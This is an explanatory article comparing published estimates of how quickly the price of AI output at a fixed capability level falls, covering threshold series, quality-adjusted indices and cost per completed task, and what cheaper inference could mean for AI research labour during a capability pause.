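# The falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability

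## What it means for a fixed level of AI capability to get cheaper

The cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability is what a buyer pays, on a given date, for AI output of a set standard. That cost has dropped fast. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word) and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% on the same test at $0.12 per million tokens, according to price data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Estimates of how fast the cost is falling range from about 2 times a year to 900 times a year, partly because researchers measure different things and call them all "the cost of AI".

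### Models, tokens and scores

Most of these systems are large language models, which are very large mathematical functions that take in text and produce a continuation one token at a time. A model's parameters are the numbers inside the function, and there are often billions of them. The "405B" in the name of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stands for 405 billion parameters. Developers find good values for the parameters by training the model, which means running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting the parameters until its output improves.

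Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, also distinguishes the computation used to pre-train a system from the computation used to run it. A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its customers, whereas every use of the model adds to the inference bill. The computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a smaller model that does equally well is cheaper to run.

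Providers charge by the token, usually at one rate for the text a customer sends and a higher rate for the text the model writes. Analysts often blend the two into a single price per token. If input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10, and customers send three tokens for each one they get back, the blended price is $4 per million tokens.

The price of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price per token, so it can rise even when the price per token falls. Many recent models "reason", writing out long intermediate steps before answering, and the customer pays for those steps too. A model that charges half as much per token but writes four times as many tokens costs twice as much per task. If it also fails half the time and has to be run again after each failure, the average price of a success doubles again.

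Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these "open-weight" models. Several companies may compete to sell access to the same one. The parameters of proprietary models such as GPT-4 are secret, so only the developer and its chosen partners can offer them.

A benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, is a set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers who study prices also use OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition-style mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which contains software-engineering tasks.

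A fixed level of capability can be defined precisely as a minimum score on a chosen benchmark. Epoch AI takes its thresholds from the scores of well-known models, then looks for the cheapest later model that reaches each one. One threshold is GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 Turbo met it for $15 per million tokens in November 2023, Claude 3 Haiku for $0.50 in March 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Flash for $0.13 in May 2024.

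Any model that scores at least the threshold counts, so the buyer sometimes gets a better model as well as a cheaper one. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, counts even though it scored 50%, far above the threshold. On the same test at the same date, the cheapest model that meets a low threshold can never cost more than the cheapest one that meets a higher threshold, since any model that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

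The definition's weak point is that two models with equal scores may not be equally useful. Developers can make a cheap model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so some of the measured fall in cost may be an artefact of the tests. Any such brittleness hardly matters to someone buying answers to exam questions, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants the cheap model to do research.

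### Four quantities that share a name

**The list price of one unchanged model** is what a provider charges for a particular named model, and for proprietary models it rarely changes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found only one change in a proprietary model's token price in snapshots from April 2024 to November 2025. There are earlier exceptions, such as GPT-3, which fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $20 in September 2022 in Epoch AI's data. Prices for open-weight models can change more, because hosts can undercut each other. In the same data, the price of Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024. The lowest available price can also rise when the cheapest host stops offering an old model. A firm that built a product on one proprietary model in 2024 and never switched may have seen no saving.

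**The price of the cheapest model at a given score** is the quantity that falls quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. It drops in steps, when a new model arrives or a host cuts its price. To benefit, a buyer has to keep switching to whichever model currently reaches that score for the least money.

A provider's cost of serving a model includes chips, electricity and other expenses, and its margin is the difference between the price and that cost. Outsiders rarely see either the cost or the margin. Prices can fall because serving has become cheaper or because competition has reduced the margin, and outsiders can't separate the two from prices alone. For instance, some price lists show a model at zero dollars, which Gundlach and colleagues took to be a promotional offer and left out of their data.

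Open-weight models give a partial view of costs. Anyone can host one, so no host should be able to charge much more than the cost of the necessary hardware. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use open-weight prices as their guide to technical progress. This is a reasonable assumption about the market, but they did not check it against providers' accounts. It does fit a pattern they found among models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell abruptly at one point with no matching fall among the open-weight models. They suspect competition caused the drop.

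**The price of using the best model of the day** has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the leading models are larger and write much more text before they answer. Their extreme example is OpenAI's o3, which in its high-effort setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

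The price of a given score can fall while the price of the best available score rises. Suppose the best system today scores 60% at $1 per task. A year later, another model scores 60% for 20 cents, and a new record-holder scores 80% for $5. A buyer satisfied with 60% now pays a fifth as much, while one who wants the best score pays five times as much. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which inference becomes 10 times cheaper but one more percentage point takes 100 times as much of it, so the record score costs ten times as much.

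The price-performance frontier, the set of models that no other available model beats on both price and score, shows both movements. Over time it moves down as each old score gets cheaper, and it extends to new scores at high prices. In November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle portions of the frontier on GPQA Diamond, while proprietary models made up most of the top end.

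Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, and Epoch AI recently disagreed about which of these movements to count. Ord argued that reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success) helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. In his view, each new capability therefore comes with a high cost per use, which having more customers won't reduce. Epoch AI accepted much of this but doubted that the cost stays high. Ord's comparison of running costs used only models that were state of the art at release, which leaves out the cheaper models that reach the same level later. His data suits the question of what the next advance will cost when it is released, but Epoch's objection looks right if the question is what an existing capability will cost in two years.

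### Annual factors and halving times

An annual factor states how many times cheaper something becomes in a year. If the factor is f and the decline is steady, a price that starts at P is P/f after one year, P/f² after two, and P/fᵗ after t years. The price has halved when fᵗ equals 2, which happens at t = ln 2 / ln f years. In months:

halving time = 12 ln 2 / ln f

Epoch AI uses the example of a task that costs $50,000 with the first AI system able to do it. The table shows what that task would cost two years later, depending on the factor by which the cost falls each year.

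| Annual factor | Halving time (months) | Price of a $50,000 task after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | $12,500 |
| 3 | 7.6 | $5,600 |
| 5 | 5.2 | $2,000 |
| 10 | 3.6 | $500 |
| 40 | 2.3 | $31 |

Large differences between annual factors of price decline look smaller when expressed as halving times. Going from a 10-fold to a 40-fold decline per year shortens the halving time by only about six weeks. This still has a large effect on the final price because the halvings compound.

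Factors also multiply, so if better software makes a task 3 times cheaper in a year and better chips make it 2 times cheaper, together they make it 6 times cheaper. The annual factor is the fall over a period raised to the power of 12 divided by the period's length in months. For example, a threefold fall in eight months is 3 to the power 1.5, or about 5.2 times a year. The conversion assumes that the pace continues, which is a strong assumption when the period is short. Epoch AI gives a similar caution about its fastest rates, which come from the final year of its data.

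### The question about research labour

The price of a fixed level of capability matters differently if people deliberately hold AI at that level. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends something close to this in *AI 2040*, a plan in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the project, described the middle of the plan in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and an international agreement then holds capability there. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

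Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would finish that work in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy, human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed would finish it in a few years. Carlsmith makes the more general point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety research takes time, and that human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow. He adds that time still matters even if AI systems do most of the work. So the case for a pause depends partly on how much research the AI systems available during it can do, and that depends partly on how many of them can run.

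In the interview, Kokotajlo describes the AI population doubling once or twice a year, which he attributes to the production of more chips and robots. The population could also grow if engineers find ways to get the same capability from less computation, because existing chips could then run more copies of the model. A copy here is one instance of the model working at a given speed.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers enforcing a temporary pause in the United States by requiring AI companies to use all their computation to serve outside customers. Human-driven improvements in inference efficiency would continue, and the proposal lists this as a pitfall because a pause is meant to halt progress. The same improvements would help anyone who wants more safety research from a fixed stock of chips. Under the rule, though, a company could still write better software for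 running its existing models, but it could hardly train a smaller model to replace them.

Under the assumption of frozen capability, the best available systems stop becoming more capable but may still become cheaper to run. Let C be the computation per second that a fixed stock of chips can deliver, and let c be the computation per second that one copy of a system needs at the frozen level. The chips can then run C/c copies at once. If c falls by a factor of g each year while C stays the same, the number of copies grows by a factor of g each year. At g = 3, it would double every 7.6 months, by the same formula that gives the halving time of a price.

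Substituting a published price decline for g would be a mistake, because prices also fall when new chips cost less for the same performance and when providers accept thinner margins. Neither change lets an existing chip run more copies. More copies also don't necessarily produce more research, since they may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experimental results. With capability held fixed, the two quantities to estimate are how many more copies the same chips could run each year and how much more research those copies would get done.

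## The price per token at a fixed benchmark score

Most published rates of decline are for the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published the best-known estimates of this kind in March 2025, including the figure of 900 times a year and some much lower ones.

### Epoch AI's threshold method

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold. Epoch AI sets a new threshold each time a model beats every earlier model on that benchmark.
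2. Give each model a single price. Epoch AI blends three parts input to one part output, and uses the developer's own price where there is one. For models that only outside hosts sell, it takes the median host.
3. Go through the models in order of release. Keep a model if it scores at least the threshold and costs less than every earlier model that did.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. If p is the price and t the time in years, the line is ln p = a − bt, and the annual factor is e^b. Epoch AI reports a rate only if the series has at least four prices.

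Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU (general knowledge), MATH-500 and MATH level 5 (mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two chatbots' answers. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they write so many more tokens that their price per token would be misleading.

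The newest model in these data is Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025, so the rates describe only the period from late 2021 to early 2025. The 21 series are much weaker evidence than 21 independent measurements would be, because they overlap heavily. They draw on only 36 distinct prices, and in nine of them the last and lowest price is for the same model, Phi 4.

When Epoch AI excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold per year. The rate rose even for scores that models had first reached before 2024, so the increase didn't come only from faster declines at newer thresholds, and prices probably did fall faster in 2024.

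### GPT-4's score, step by step

The series for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond has six prices. The last column gives the price on Epoch AI's fitted line at the same date.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
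| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The price fell by a factor of about 312 in the 21 months from the first row to the last, which is a factor of about 27 per year (312^(12/21)). The fitted line gives a factor of about 40 per year because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

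The four middle prices make the fitted line steeper than a line drawn straight from the first price to the last. That straight line would pass through about $4.50 in November 2023 and $0.84 in May 2024, but the actual prices were $15 and $0.13.

The price fell by a factor of almost 290 in the first 14 months and then by 8% in the next seven, so neither 27 nor 40 describes well what buyers saw. In a single week it fell by a factor of 12, from $6.00 for Mistral Large to $0.50 for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku scored exactly 33%, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 percentage points, so Haiku could easily have missed the threshold. The price would then have fallen in April instead, with two open-weight models at $1.20 and $0.89, and the total fall would have been the same.

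The price levels off at the end only for the 33% threshold. At GPT-4 Turbo's score of 50%, the cheapest model still cost $2.19 in September 2024, and Phi 4 cut that 18-fold to $0.12 in December. The same release lowered the price of a 33% score by one cent. For the 50% series, the fitted line gives a slower decline than the endpoints, about 47 times a year compared with about 80, which is the reverse of the 33% series.

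The figure of 900 also depends on Phi 4. It is the annual rate fitted to the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. Over seven months, that price fell from $7.50 to $6.00, then to $2.19, and finally to $0.12 with Phi 4. The total drop was a factor of about 62, but only 3.4 before Phi 4 arrived. The fit extends the seven-month pace to a full year, and nothing in Epoch AI's data actually became 900 times cheaper within twelve months.

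The price of GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU fell the slowest, from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months, or by a factor of about 9 per year. This series started at a low price, and all 21 series end between $0.07 and $0.18, whatever score they require. A series' rate therefore depends mostly on its starting price and how soon a model costing about ten cents reached the score. This accounts for much of the spread in rates from 9 to 900, and it is a reason to be careful about applying any of them to a score that already costs ten cents.

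### Ten times a year

An older estimate comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a post for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It tracks the cheapest model each month with an MMLU score of at least 42, among models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's Llama models on outside hosts. The price fell from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in November 2021 to $0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B three years later, a factor of 1,000, or 10 per year. At an MMLU score of 83, the price had fallen by a factor of 62 since March 2023, or about 12 per year.

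This estimate comes from an investor who ends his post by telling readers that it is a great time to be an entrepreneur, but the arithmetic holds up. Epoch AI's fit for GPT-3's score on MMLU, over almost the same three years, gives a price decline of about 12 times a year. Appenzeller also thought the decline might slow down, and he noted that OpenAI's best model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

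Another popular figure, a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance, is also a threshold series. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) traces it to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which put the price of a model scoring 64.8% on MMLU at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's data has the same prices and shows that the first tenfold drop came within about three months, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2.00. Libnanews warns against extending the series to 2026 without repeating the method.

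### Price tiers

Studies that follow the whole market find much slower declines. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 prices from the launches and price changes of well-known models since 2020. Du sorted the models into economy (under $0.50 per million input tokens), mid ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (over $5) tiers, and fitted an exponential decline to each.

Economy prices halved every 1.10 years and mid-tier prices every 1.55 years, equivalent to annual factors of about 1.9 and 1.6. Both fits are loose, with time explaining 19% of the variation among the 23 economy prices and 31% among the 25 mid-tier prices. Flagship prices halved every 3.59 years, but time explains only 3% of their variation, so that estimate means very little.

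The tiers are a bigger problem than the small samples. Du sorts models by market position and price, so a model that becomes cheap enough tends to leave its tier, and the tier's average misses the price drop that moved it out. Du also sorts inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a flagship model but using its $30 price as the first step in the mid tier's typical path. And the models in a tier get better over time, so a tier's half-life describes the price of a class of product rather than the price of a fixed level of capability. Du separately estimates that the cost at equal quality fell 99.3% from early 2023 to late 2025, or by a factor of about 6 per year. That estimate rests on a rough quality score from 0 to 100, but it is much closer to the threshold studies.

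### An index adjusted for quality

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to hold quality fixed across the whole market. The data are 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. The index uses the 500 or so models that have both prices and scores.

Zhu first estimates one capability number, θ, for each model. The assumption is that

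logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error

where d is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and the logit is a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Fitting all the benchmarks together puts models on a common scale even if they never took the same test.

The second step is a regression of prices on capability:

log price = α + βθ + δₜ + error

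Here β measures how much more a capable model costs than a weak one, and δₜ is the general level of prices in month t after adjusting for capability. The fall in δₜ is the quality-adjusted decline in price. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used the same approach for computers. Zhu re-estimates it over rolling 13-month windows so that the premium for capability can change.

Zhu also computes matched-model indices, which follow each listed model's own price from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, these fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in natural logs), while the quality-adjusted index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), or a factor of 1.7. The 95% interval for the quality-adjusted decline is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89 in logs. Handling the error in θ differently, or leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, gives central estimates from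 0.34 to 0.89, or a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 a year.

The first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, from August 2026, gave faster rates of 0.10 and 0.73, the second of which is about 2 times a year. Zhu took the August 2026 prices from live websites and all earlier prices from archives, and the large fall in August turned out to reflect the change of source. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. The revised version, from November 2026, therefore uses prices only through July.

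The average list price of the models on sale rose over the period by 0.07 a year in logs, so the whole quality-adjusted decline comes from buyers getting more capable models for roughly the same money. Half of the decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025, and the models that moved the index most in those months were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026, the central estimate is that the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

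### Why averages fall more slowly

Suppose the market starts with one model, A, at $10. A year later A still costs $10, a much better model B also costs $10, and a small model C matches A's capability for $1. The threshold method records a tenfold fall at A's level. A matched-model index records no change, because A's price hasn't moved and the index can't use B or C until it has two prices for each. The geometric mean of the list prices falls from $10 to about $4.60, a factor of 2.2. A hedonic regression estimates a price between $1 and $10 for A's level of capability, because A and C are equally capable but sell at those two prices.

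The averages fall more slowly mainly because old models stay on the price list after better deals appear, and an average counts them fully while the threshold method ignores them. The lowest price also tends to drop simply because more models qualify. In Zhu's data, 14 models were above the January 2025 median capability in that month, and 268 were above it in July 2026. The threshold series is more useful to a buyer who will switch to any model that scores high enough, while a statistical agency that wants a price index for the whole market needs the average.

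But averaging doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability, which is close to Epoch AI's method, and still found slow declines. Above the January 2025 median, the lowest price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year (0.46 in natural logs). Above the 75th percentile, it fell by a factor of 2.3 a year (0.84 in natural logs), though that estimate is very uncertain.

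| Series | What it holds fixed | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | a benchmark score | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Appenzeller | an MMLU score of 42 | Nov 2021 to Nov 2024 | 10 |
| Du, economy tier | a price band | Dec 2022 to Mar 2026 | 1.9 |
| Du, mid tier | a price band | June 2020 to Dec 2025 | 1.6 |
| Zhu, cheapest capable model | a minimum capability | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
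| Zhu, quality-adjusted average | estimated capability | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, matched models | the model itself | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

Epoch AI's data end one month after Zhu's begin. By then the price at many scores was already about ten cents per million tokens, so one would expect prices at those scores to fall more slowly afterward. But Gundlach and colleagues, whose data run to November 2025, found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. And in a subset of 56 models for which Zhu had usage data from 2025, quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of about 7 in a year, or about 21 when each model was weighted by the tokens customers bought. This suggests that the models people use got cheaper much faster than the average listing, though the subset covers only one marketplace.

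### Prices in 2026

Zhu's index was flat in the first half of 2026, which fits the news reports. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), a June article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese and foreign providers had raised prices earlier in the year before a wave of cuts. DeepSeek, for example, cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May.

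Prices also turned down for American businesses. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, calculated that the average price its customers paid per million tokens peaked at $1.15 in March and fell to $0.68 by early September, as Roytburg reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). The decline was uneven. Anthropic's average price jumped when the company launched Fable 5, and OpenAI's jumped when it launched Sol, before both drifted back down.

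These averages do not hold capability fixed. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing simpler models. Between early August and September, the share of usage going to the most advanced models dropped from about 53% to 45%. A shift like that can lower the average even if no prices change. A firm that splits its tokens evenly between a $10 model and a $1 model pays $5.50 on average. If it sends only a fifth of them to the $10 model, it pays $2.80.

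Some of the cuts were real, and they were much larger than the average fall of 7% a year in the prices of existing models in Zhu's data. Roytburg reports that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% by September. OpenAI then halved the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that month, and Anthropic made large cuts to the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. A matched-model index would reflect cuts like these, so the gap between Zhu's two measures should narrow if they continue.

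Prices kept falling in the autumn. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price weighted by token volume was 39% lower in November than in October, while customers used 79% more tokens and spent 8% more. If prices fell 39% every month for a year, they would drop by a factor of almost 400, which shows why one month is no basis for an annual rate.

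Other measures did not all move together. A token-price index from the data company Silicon Data rose during the summer but had dropped sharply by November, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026). The price of renting AI chips rose over the year while token prices fell, Phillips reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026). Phillips also cautioned in *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) that no single token price covers all activity.

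List prices from 10 November 2026, which Libnanews collected, allow a rough comparison with the older data. On Epoch AI's blend of three input tokens to one output token, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.20 per million tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol $4 and Claude Fable 5.2 $16. Luna was the cheapest model in that comparison and still cost more per token than Phi 4 had two years earlier. Luna is presumably far more capable, but list prices don't measure the difference. The price per token had little room to fall for scores that a model costing $0.10 per million tokens could already reach in 2024. The large savings since then are more likely to be at scores that only expensive models, or none, could reach in 2024.

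## The price of a completed task

Someone who wants a bug fixed or a theorem proved pays for every token the model writes and for every failed attempt, so a model with cheaper tokens can cost more per completed task.

The investor Tunguz gave an example in June 2026, using figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within a point of each other on the company's Intelligence Index, but running the index cost $3,357 on GPT-5.5 and $4,685 on Opus 4.8. Opus presumably used more tokens, because its token prices were no higher. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a paper about coding agents, lists July prices of $5 per million input tokens for both models, and $25 per million output tokens for Opus and $30 for GPT-5.5. If output tokens accounted for the full cost of both runs, Opus produced about 67% more of them.

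Models that reason at length make such gaps common. They tend to get more accurate as one spends more on running them, as Cottier noted in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. One model can therefore have a range of prices per task, depending on how long the customer lets it work.

### Cost-of-pass

Erol and colleagues proposed a measure that counts both tokens and failures in *Cost-of-pass* (2025). It is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

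cost-of-pass = c / r

where c is the expected cost of an attempt and r is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The formula describes a buyer who keeps trying until an attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the buyer needs 1/r attempts on average and pays c for each. Two invented models show how this can reverse a ranking by token price.

| | Model A | Model B |
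|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Success rate | 20% | 90% |
| Cost-of-pass | $0.50 | $0.33 |

Model B's tokens cost five times as much, but each success costs a third less.

The formula assumes that the buyer can check each attempt for free. If a person charges $1 per check, the expected cost of a success rises to $5.50 with Model A and $1.44 with Model B, because A needs five checks on average and B needs about 1.1. When checking is expensive, as it often is in research, the success rate can matter far more than the price of tokens.

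Retrying a failed problem helps only if the model sometimes solves it. Two models can both score 50%, one by solving every problem half the time and the other by always solving the same half of the problems. Retrying helps only the first model. The cost-of-pass, which is the expected cost of getting a correct answer, is infinite for a problem that a model never solves, however cheap each attempt is.

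According to Gundlach and colleagues, Erol and colleagues found that the cost-of-pass fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 and 3.2 a year on AIME 2024. Both are mathematics tests, so the rate depends heavily on the test even within one subject.

### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group MIT FutureTech, estimated how fast the cost of running an entire benchmark falls when the score stays the same. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest token prices in archived Artificial Analysis pages from April 2024 to November 2025. A model whose price changed counts more than once, so they had 138 data points from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

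For each benchmark they fitted the regression

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t + error

where the price is the cost of running the benchmark once and t is time. The term with the score accounts for better models costing more to run. With t in years and natural logarithms, β₂ is the yearly change in the log price at a constant score, and the annual factor is e^(−β₂). A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 a year.

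The price includes the cost of the questions a model gets wrong. At a fixed score, the number of correct answers is constant, so the cost per correct answer falls at the same rate as the cost of the run.

The main estimates use only models that were on the price-performance frontier when they came out.

| Benchmark | Annual factor, frontier models | 90% interval | Annual factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
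| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from a moderate price rise (a factor below 1) to a 32-fold fall. The estimate is based on 13 data points, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is consistent with no progress. It is the weakest of the three estimates but the most relevant to research labour, because SWE-bench Verified is the test closest to an AI researcher's work.

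Prices fell more slowly among all models than among those on the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because developers often aim for things other than a good score at a low price, such as speed. The frontier filter probably also makes the fitted decline steeper, because it keeps an expensive model from 2024 if nothing earlier beat it but drops an equally expensive model from 2025 with the same score.

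The frontier rates are still well below the median 50-fold annual decline that Epoch AI found for token prices in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues say this is because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models write, their data begin later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Counting tokens can't explain the whole difference, because some other studies that count them find much faster declines.

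### New scores and old ones

The regression gives each benchmark a single rate of decline, but the rate varies greatly by score. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores and tracked the cheapest in each group, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7 a year in the lowest. They found no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%.

One suggestion is that developers may make more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs at high scores. Another possibility is that a score is most expensive when a model first reaches it, because nobody has yet tried to reach it cheaply.

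Epoch AI returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report by Emberson and Roodman, which estimates that the cost falls by a factor of 13 a year. The report tracks the cheapest way to reach each score since 2023. Zhu explains that the search covers different models, reasoning settings and token limits. The report uses five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME, chess puzzles, puzzles from a "mystery game", and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

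Costs fell by an average of 47% a quarter, and the decline slowed with time since a score was first reached. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fell by 66% a quarter when a model first set a record and by 32% a quarter two years later. If the cost falls by a fraction p each quarter, it falls by a factor of 1/(1 − p)⁴ over a year, so these rates are equivalent to annual falls of about 75-fold at the start and 4.7-fold after two years. If the rate slows evenly in between, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second.

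The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after the score is first achieved. While developers keep setting records, some scores are always in this early phase, and they raise the average rate of decline. After a freeze in capability, no new scores enter it. A planner who assumed a 13-fold annual fall in the fifth year of a freeze would probably overestimate the decline by a wide margin, even if efficiency accounted for all of that rate.

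Emberson and Roodman offer one explanation unrelated to efficiency, which is that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that they did not test this. The slowdown was also pronounced on only three of the five benchmarks.

The report's most striking example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond after a correction for guessing, which means answering 81.25% of the test's four-option questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 reached that score at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it at $0.0004, a 725-fold fall according to Pplware. This is equivalent to an annual fall of more than 80-fold, close to the rate Emberson and Roodman find for new records.

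The type of task affects how fast costs fall less than the age of the score does. Costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the games (roughly 7- to 9-fold a year) and by 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics (roughly 16- to 19-fold a year). All five benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and none involves weeks of work on an open problem. According to the report, developers may also train models specifically for popular tests, and real customers don't constantly switch to the cheapest model.

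### Coding, mathematics and puzzles

Two coding benchmarks show how much the statistical method can matter. WeirdML gives a model five tries at each of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, in which it writes code and revises it after feedback. Its maintainers ran nearly all the major models and tracked the cheapest one at each score from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points. They divided each cost series by its starting value and fitted a single line to all of them. They then did the same for Aider Polyglot, which has 225 programming exercises in six languages.

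The table shows the halving times in months for three ways of fitting the line, with the equivalent annual factors in brackets.

| Benchmark | Errors assumed in cost | Errors assumed in both | Errors assumed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 2.37 (33) | 1.99 (65) | 1.67 (146) |
| Aider Polyglot | 2.43 (31) | 1.41 (365) | 1.03 (about 3,200) |

The left column shows the usual regression of cost on time and is the best one to compare with other studies. The more the left and right columns differ, the more loosely the points fit a line. Dividing the right-hand halving time by the left-hand one gives the share of the variation that the line explains, which is about 70% for WeirdML and 42% for Aider Polyglot. The maintainers' headline figure of a halving every two months for WeirdML comes from the middle column.

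Even the left column may overstate how fast the cost of reaching an old score has fallen. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per WeirdML task in June 2023, and Llama 3.3 70B later matched its score for $0.0014. The cost fell about 430-fold, or 16-fold a year if spread over the 26 months to August 2025, when the data end. The fitted line is probably steeper because it includes higher scores that models had only recently reached.

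The maintainers ran the models in summer 2025 and applied that summer's prices to earlier months. This makes little difference for proprietary models, whose prices rarely change, but it could understate the initial cost of open-weight models. The Aider Polyglot data cover only about a year and leave out many small, cheap models that might have reached the lower scores for less.

Reaching a given score on FrontierMath became cheaper in 2025 even though each token became more expensive. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April. GPT-5.2, at its low setting, needed about 5 million in December, Epoch AI reports. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6 but the cost fell only by a factor of about 3, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Token prices alone would have been a misleading guide to the cost of the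 task. The fall in cost is equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year, although a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

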